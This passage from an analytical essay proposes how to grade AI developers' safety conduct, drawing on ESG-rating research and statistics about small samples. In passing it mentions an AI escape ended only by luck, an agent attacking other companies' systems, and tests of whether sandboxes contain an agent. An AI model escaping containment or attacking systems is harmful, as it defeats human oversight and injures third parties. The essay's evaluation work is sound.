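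For AI developers, a rater should combine incidents differently for the harm level and the safeguard level. The harm level rises by one when the number of victims grows tenfold, so the rater can add up the victims of separate incidents without letting minor cases dominate the result. Nine deaths in nine incidents have a harm level of 5, the same as one death, and a tenth death raises it to 6. The worst open case should set the safeguard level, because ten small lapses are not as serious as one escape that ended only by luck. A repeat of the same failure already raises the safeguard level by one. The rater should also report the number of open cases, so that readers can tell a single lapse from a pattern.

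### How the AI Safety Index combines words and deeds

The Future of Life Institute's index is an average. The incident indicator, which makes up just under 2 per cent of the overall grade if every indicator in a domain counts equally, is not the only one that concerns conduct. At least four others depend wholly or partly on what a company has done:

| Indicator | Domain | Share of overall grade with equal weights |
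|---|---|---|
| Major Safety Incidents & Response | Current Harms | 1.9% |
| Military Use of AI | Current Harms | 1.9% |
| Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record | Governance and Accountability | 4.2% |
| Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications | Information Sharing | 1.7% |
| Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations | Information Sharing | 1.7% |

Together they come to about 11 per cent. Some of that is still policy, because the indicator on serious incident reporting covers a company's commitments as well as its record. The four safety benchmarks add another 7 per cent for how models behave in tests, but test results can't show what happened to the people who used the product.

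These percentages follow from the number of indicators in each domain rather than from anyone's choice, which is why a company's treatment of whistleblowers would count for more than twice as much as all its safety incidents. Reviewers evidently did not keep to equal weights, since Future of Life Institute staff report that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results.

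The effect on the overall grade is still limited. If xAI had matched Google DeepMind's C for Current Harms, its overall score would have risen from 0.65 to between 0.87 and 1.03, which is a D- or at best a D. So the Grok images and the other differences between the two companies in this domain together lowered xAI's overall grade by one or two steps.

Averaging also hides gaps between a company's policies and its conduct within a domain. The Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but reported that the company enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. Meta's D+ for Governance and Accountability covers both findings, along with its company structure. A Meta employee deciding whether to report a safety problem would learn much more from the two findings than from the D+.

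Some conduct is graded as policy. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, mainly in the Safety Frameworks domain, for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause development. Anthropic still got the best grade there, a B-, because its framework was the most detailed. The reviewers had to weigh the quality of that framework against the retreat from an earlier one, and the grade doesn't show how they did so.

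### Letter grades for a public scorecard

Separate grades for policy and conduct suit a public scorecard best. Most of its readers want to know whether a developer has made serious commitments and whether it keeps them, and they can't learn either from an average. They don't need a single number to sort by, because they aren't choosing shares. Separate grades also let the scorecard report "not enough evidence", which a formula would have to replace with a number.

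The scorecard could give each developer three letters, one for policy, one for harm and one for safeguards. The policy letter can come from an existing index. The other two need a conversion from the severity levels, for example:

| Letter | Harm level | Safeguard level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1–2 | 1 |
| C | 3–4 | 2 |
| D | 5–6 | 3 |
| F | 7 or more | 4–5 |

The grade boundaries are a matter of judgement. Under the ones used here, one death gives a D for harm and a hundred deaths give an F. A developer with hundreds of millions of users will find it hard to keep an A, so the rater should print the rate per user beside the letter where it has usable numbers.

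Applied to one incident each, with the Institute's summer grade for Safety Frameworks as the policy letter, the scorecard would look like this:

| Developer and incident | Policy | Harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok images | D | F | D |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | C+ | B | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, research agent | D- | A | C |

A full scorecard would cover each developer's whole record, and the letters could be worse. But even these rows contain information that a single grade would lose. OpenAI has the best policy letter of the three developers and the worst safeguards letter. Averaging its three letters would give a C-, which describes none of them.

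Journalists will ask for an overall grade anyway, and some will calculate one if the rater does not supply it. A rater that publishes one should use a cap. The overall grade would equal the policy letter, but could be no more than one full letter above the worse of the two conduct letters. OpenAI's C+ would then become a D because of this one incident. To raise that D, OpenAI would first have to show that its safeguards had improved, whereas under an average or a discount it could partly raise its grade by rewriting its safety framework.

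The cap would not lower the overall grades of xAI and Alibaba Cloud, because their policy letters are already low. Since an incident cannot change the overall grade of a developer already graded that low, the three letters should still be printed next to it. If either conduct letter is missing for lack of evidence, the rater should withhold the overall grade too. Otherwise a developer could escape the cap by keeping its incidents secret.

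## Testing whether controversy scores measure conduct

Grades that follow written rules can be consistent and still be wrong. Researchers test whether a score measures conduct by comparing it with other providers' scores for the same companies, or with later events such as fines, spills and scandals. They have often tested whole ESG ratings this way, but controversy scores much less often.

### Whether providers agree

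*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six providers' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Agreement across all six providers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

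"Aggregate Confusion" examined why ESG ratings disagree by sorting the providers' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimating how much weight each provider gave to each category. Differences in weights explained only 6 per cent of the divergence. Differences in scope explained 38 per cent, for example when one provider counts lobbying and another ignores it. The remaining 56 per cent came from measurement, for example when one provider judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Providers' data correlated at only 0.59 even on whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people. Two AI raters who agreed on every weight could therefore still publish very different grades.

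Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that gets a good score from a provider in one category tends to get good scores from that provider in others. The effect explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores after they allowed for the company and the category. An AI reviewer who admires a developer's research could similarly judge its incidents leniently.

Three of the six providers collected data on environmental fines, but the estimated weight of those fines was zero in all three ratings. This raises doubt about whether ESG ratings reflect conduct. It doesn't prove that the providers ignored fines, because related categories, such as toxic spills, may carry some of the same information.

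There is less evidence on controversy scores alone. The asset manager Aviva Investors (2021) compared MSCI's scores with ISS's. MSCI gave its worst score to 28 of 6,969 companies and ISS to 107 of 3,820, but both flagged only seven companies, including Shell. If the comparison covers the worst scores, two unrelated lists of these sizes would have shared about one company by chance, so the providers do detect something in common. Much of the difference probably comes from their rules, since ISS requires verification for a red signal and MSCI does not.

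Agreement between raters can also mislead, because raters may influence each other. MIT Sloan describes a test made possible when one provider rewrote its historical scores in 2020, leaving researchers with both versions. MSCI's rating changes had followed the scores its rivals published at the time, not the rewritten ones, so MSCI seems to have been reacting to its rivals as well as to the companies. An AI rater that reads the Future of Life Institute's grades before setting its own would risk the same false agreement.

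Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) still find some signal in the scores, especially in their relationship with share returns. They oppose standardising ESG ratings because that would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

### Whether good policies predict good conduct

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2008) reports one of the few tests that do not depend on the press. It compares the environmental ratings of KLD, an American provider that MSCI later bought, with regulators' data on 588 US companies between 1991 and 2003. KLD listed "strengths", such as recycling and pollution prevention, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste and regulatory problems. The strengths, which are more like a policy score than the concerns are, had no large or statistically significant relationship with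 a company's later pollution, penalties or spills.

*Corporate scandals and the reliability of ESG assessments* (Utz, 2019) examines companies' ESG scores before 67 scandals that broke between 2004 and 2014. The table gives the companies' average scores from the provider Asset4 in the year before the scandal, on a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of about 50. The category score combines several indicators, including the other two in the table. The monitoring score is one of the indicators that Utz treats as a measure of company strategy.

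| Type of scandal | Scandals | Category score | Monitoring score | Controversy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, corruption and fraud | 35 | 71 | 65 | 26 |
| Human rights, including child labour | 18 | 87 | 80 | 46 |
| Pollution | 9 | 80 | 74 | 32 |
| Product recalls | 5 | 70 | 53 | 13 |

Companies about to face a human rights scandal had an average human rights score of 87. Their controversy scores were already below average, but this was not visible in the combined score. The companies' broader environmental and social scores barely reflected the scandals even after they became public.

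The table doesn't prove that low controversy scores predict scandals. Utz did not compare these companies with similar ones that avoided scandal, and most were very large. Since large companies tend to have better policy scores and worse controversy scores anyway, size could explain much of this pattern.

Newer studies mostly reach similar conclusions. Dorfleitner and Kreuzer (2024) studied more than 6,100 companies in 44 countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that companies that put more effort into social responsibility had more scandals. Mirova's *Controversies ESG integration* summarises a study by Manuel Kathan, Sebastian Utz and others of 417 greenwashing cases at large European companies. High-scoring companies and large companies faced the most accusations, and LSEG's scores had a 57 per cent correlation with what companies claimed. Bams and Kroft (2023) found that promised improvements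 had not appeared up to 15 years later, and that cheaper capital gives companies a reason to inflate their ratings.

Other evidence points the other way. According to Mirova, George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon combined the ratings of three providers and found that higher-rated companies later received more positive news. Altiorem's *Corporate sustainability and scandals* describes a study of listed companies from 2010 to 2022 in which those more closely aligned with the UN's development goals had fewer and milder scandals. But positive news can include a company's own good works, and alignment with the UN goals is not the same as having good policies.

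Almost all these studies rely on news or accusations, so attention bias affects them. The KLD study measured pollution and penalties from official data, so it deserves more weight despite its age. Its findings give a rater little reason to predict a developer's behavior from a well-written safety framework.

### Whether past controversies predict new ones

KLD's concerns predicted companies' later performance better than its strengths did. Chatterji and colleagues estimated how a company with one additional concern performed two years later, compared with companies of similar size in the same industry. They then repeated the calculation controlling for the company's earlier performance, to test whether the rating predicted anything beyond the tendency of heavy polluters to remain heavy polluters.

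| Outcome | With one more concern | After allowing for earlier performance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.23 instead of 1.06 | 1.15 instead of 1.06 |
| Chance of a major spill | 16.6% instead of 14.0% | 16.1% instead of 14.0% |

The concerns therefore added information to the previous figures, but KLD still missed many offenders. Of the 35 companies with the highest penalties relative to sales, it had flagged only 49 per cent for regulatory problems, compared with 68 per cent of the companies with the highest penalties in dollars. This suggests that KLD was more likely to miss smaller offenders.

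*Managing corporate controversies*, by the asset manager Schroders, reports no meaningful relationship between the number of controversies a company has had and its chance of another. This conflicts with Glossner's finding that past incidents predict new ones, perhaps partly because Glossner took severity into account, while a simple count gives a minor complaint the same weight as a refinery explosion.

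MSCI has tested its scores against company earnings. In MSCI's *When Scandals Are Market Signals* (2025), the data scientist Drashti Shah reported that earnings per share generally grew more slowly over the next three years at companies that lost their green flag. Results varied greatly between companies, and MSCI has a commercial interest in the result.

Shah's team also removed companies with controversies from a hypothetical global portfolio. Removing those with red or orange flags barely changed returns. Removing those with yellow flags as well made risk-adjusted returns worse, largely because this excluded many large companies, whose shares did well in those years. Excluding Apple, Amazon and Meta over social controversies lowered returns for the same reason. These returns don't show whether the allegations were true or whether the companies' conduct improved, so they are a poor test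 of a conduct score.

Attention bias can also make past and later incidents look linked, so a better test would use outcomes recorded by someone other than the press.

### Volkswagen and Boohoo

Chen (2023) recounts in *Investigate The ESG Scoring Methodology* that the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of designing its cars to evade emissions tests. According to Utz, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index had confirmed Volkswagen's membership days earlier. The index removed the company immediately after the accusation.

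A public warning had appeared in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which two diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than US law allowed. Both were Volkswagens, but the researchers identified the cars only by letter, so a search for allegations against Volkswagen would probably have missed the report. The source protocol's holding file for unattributed incidents is meant for such cases.

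After the scandal, the opposite problem arose. MSCI still gave Volkswagen a controversy score of 0 in 2021, although Aviva Investors judged that the company had made significant organisational changes. Reorganising does not prove that a company has stopped cheating, but investors could not tell from the score whether a company was trying to reform.

In July 2020, the Sunday Times reported that workers in a Leicester factory making clothes for Boohoo, a British online fashion retailer, could expect as little as £3.50 an hour, far below the legal minimum wage. At the time, Boohoo had an AA rating from MSCI, the second-highest grade. Journalists had written about illegal pay in Leicester's clothing factories for years, and a committee of MPs had questioned a Boohoo executive on the subject in 2018. Much of the earlier coverage concerned the city's factories in general, so it was easy to leave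 off any one retailer's record.

Boohoo commissioned a review from the barrister Alison Levitt, who concluded in September 2020 that the allegations about pay and conditions were substantially true and that the company's monitoring had been inadequate. Boohoo later cut the number of its suppliers and published a list of them.

### What companies do after a downgrade

A score that predicted nothing could still be useful if it made companies behave better. In *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024) followed 6,149 companies from 2018 to 2023 to study a change in Refinitiv's scoring. In April 2020, Refinitiv stopped giving companies half marks for information they had not disclosed. Scores fell for 86 per cent of companies, and the average score fell by 7.8 points out of 100.

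Companies that lost the most points later recovered more of them, mainly by disclosing more. Among those that lost over 10 points, only 40 per cent had published a sustainability report before the change, but more than 80 per cent had done so two years later. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40 to 60 per cent. Carbon intensity fell substantially in a different group, high-emission companies whose scores the change had raised. These trends had started before April 2020, so Kiesel and Schnitzler do not claim that the lower scores caused them.

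Their review of earlier work describes similar behaviour. Interviews at 18 Italian companies found that managers mainly improved disclosure, and a study of changes in Sustainalytics' criteria found that companies responded in small ways and did not change their operations.

Investor pressure also seems to have little effect on operations. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023), an early version of a study of MSCI's ratings, found that US funds with an ESG mandate sold shares in downgraded companies gradually, over up to two years. In the 2024 version, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel calculated an abnormal return of −2.37 per cent in the year after a downgrade. They found no significant effect on companies' capital spending, and found that companies changed their ESG practices only in governance.

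The best evidence that ratings change conduct comes from Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, who studied nearly 600 US companies while KLD was rating more of them. Environmental performance improved more at companies whose first rating was poor than at others, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch business news site. Some of that improvement may have been a natural recovery from an unusually bad year.

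All these studies concern ESG ratings as a whole. A conduct score is harder to raise by writing reports, at least if the rater credits a repair only after an outsider has tested it. Developers might still respond by hiding incidents, which are easier to hide than a missing sustainability report.

### What nine developers can show

The results for policies probably apply to AI developers, because it is easier for any company to write a commitment than to keep it. But the size of the effects does not carry over, and a rater of AI developers cannot repeat the studies because there are too few companies to compare. Berg and colleagues had 924, while the Future of Life Institute's index has nine.

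Suppose two developers are equally careful and equally exposed, with the same number of users and the same press attention. Seven incidents occur in a year, and each is as likely to happen at one developer as at the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 2 to 5 is:

2 × (1 + 7 + 21) ÷ 2⁷ = 58 ÷ 128 ≈ 45%

The brackets contain the number of ways the luckier developer could have none, one or two of the seven incidents. The calculation doubles these numbers because either developer could be the lucky one. A journalist who saw a split of five to two might report that one company had two and a half times as many incidents as the other, although the two were equally safe.

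With 20 and 50 incidents the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand times. With only seven incidents in total, only a split of 0 to 7 would pass the usual 5 per cent test for statistical significance. If one developer really did cause incidents two and a half times as often as the other, it would account for all seven less than one time in ten, so the test would usually miss the difference.

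Incidents also tend to cluster, because one faulty model can cause several, and this makes uneven splits even more common than calculated. Grouping incidents by their underlying weakness, as the severity scale requires, removes some of the clustering but leaves fewer cases to compare.

With nine developers, the correlation between this year's grades and next year's incidents would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.54, the average between ESG providers, is clearly significant across 924 companies but could easily arise by chance across nine. Extra years of data help less than independent observations would, because a developer's staff, models and press coverage persist from one year to the next.

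Controversy scores are even harder to test against rare, extreme harms. Suppose that nine developers operate for three years without a catastrophe. The table shows how likely this record would be at different levels of risk, assuming the same risk for every developer in every year.

| Annual risk of catastrophe per developer | Chance of three years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 76% |
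| 10% | 6% |

A developer's clean record is some evidence against a 10 per cent annual risk of catastrophe, but it can barely distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk. With nine developers, a 1 per cent annual risk at each would mean a catastrophe about every 11 years on average, compared with about every 111 years at 0.1 per cent.

If a rater estimates how often severe incidents happen from smaller, more common ones, the result depends heavily on how quickly incidents become rarer as they become worse. If each tenfold increase in harm makes an incident 5 times rarer, one that is 100,000 times worse is about 3,000 times rarer, but if each increase makes it 10 times rarer, it is 100,000 times rarer. A few dozen small incidents would be too few to tell which rate is right.

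Small and large harms may also have different causes. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is weak evidence about whether its developer could contain an agent that attacks other companies' systems. The safeguard level is more relevant to catastrophes than the harm level, but its relevance is based on an engineering argument about how accidents happen, not statistics. A rater should therefore publish the conduct grades as a record of harm and weaknesses, without converting them into a probability of disaster.

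### Checks for a small scorecard

Nine developers are too few for most statistical tests, but they may have dozens of incidents between them. That is enough to test whether the grading is consistent, though such a test cannot show that the grades are right.

The first check extends the rule that two raters grade each incident's severity separately. Two teams should each start from the raw reports, because teams that share a finished case file have already agreed on which sources to believe and which incidents belong together. They then compare their decisions on grouping, proof, the developer's role, harm and safeguards one at a time, because rewriting the harm scale won't help if they disagree mostly about how many safeguards remained.

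Agreement on 24 of 30 incidents is a rate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 90 per cent. The teams should publish that interval along with Krippendorff's alpha. They can also test for the rater effect by hiding the developers' names in some of the files, though anyone who follows AI would still recognise the Hugging Face breach. The Future of Life Institute could publish an alpha for its seven reviewers without revealing who gave which grade.

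The rater should also recalculate the grades under other reasonable rules. These examples use the levels and letters proposed for the Grok images and the Hugging Face breach:

| Change to the rules | Grade affected | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm adds 2 points instead of 4 | Harm, Grok images | F | D |
| A repeated failure adds no extra level | Safeguards, Hugging Face breach | F | D |
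| Safeguard level falls every 12 months instead of every 6 | Safeguards, Hugging Face breach, one year after a verified repair | C | D |

Each change moves a grade by one letter, and the second would also raise OpenAI's capped overall grade from D to C. If any of these alternatives changes a grade, the rater should print that grade as a range, such as "D to F". It should also recalculate the grades with each incident removed in turn. The safeguard grade depends on the worst open case, so one mistaken decision can change it, and the cases that affect grades most deserve a second investigation.

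Only one of these checks, recording predictions in advance, tests the grades against later events. Each January, the rater could publish, for each developer, the probability that an incident with a safeguard level of 3 or more will come to light that year. In December, someone outside the team would decide which developers had such an incident come to light.

A simple way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If three of the nine developers had such an incident, a forecaster who gave every developer a one-in-three chance would score 0.22. A rater who gave those three 60 per cent and the other six 20 per cent would score 0.08.

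The rater should also compare its predictions with two simple alternatives, one based only on policy grades and one based only on how often the press writes about each developer. If press coverage predicts incidents as well as the conduct grades do, the grades may be measuring press attention rather than conduct. One year of results would prove little, but a conduct score that never beat these alternatives over several years would be hard to defend.

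Public incidents are still a biased outcome measure, so the rater should also predict some events that an outsider will check for at every developer. For example, the rater could predict which developers' test environments will keep an agent contained when an evaluator tries to get it out. Such a test requires access that few evaluators have today, and all nine developers would have to accept the same test.
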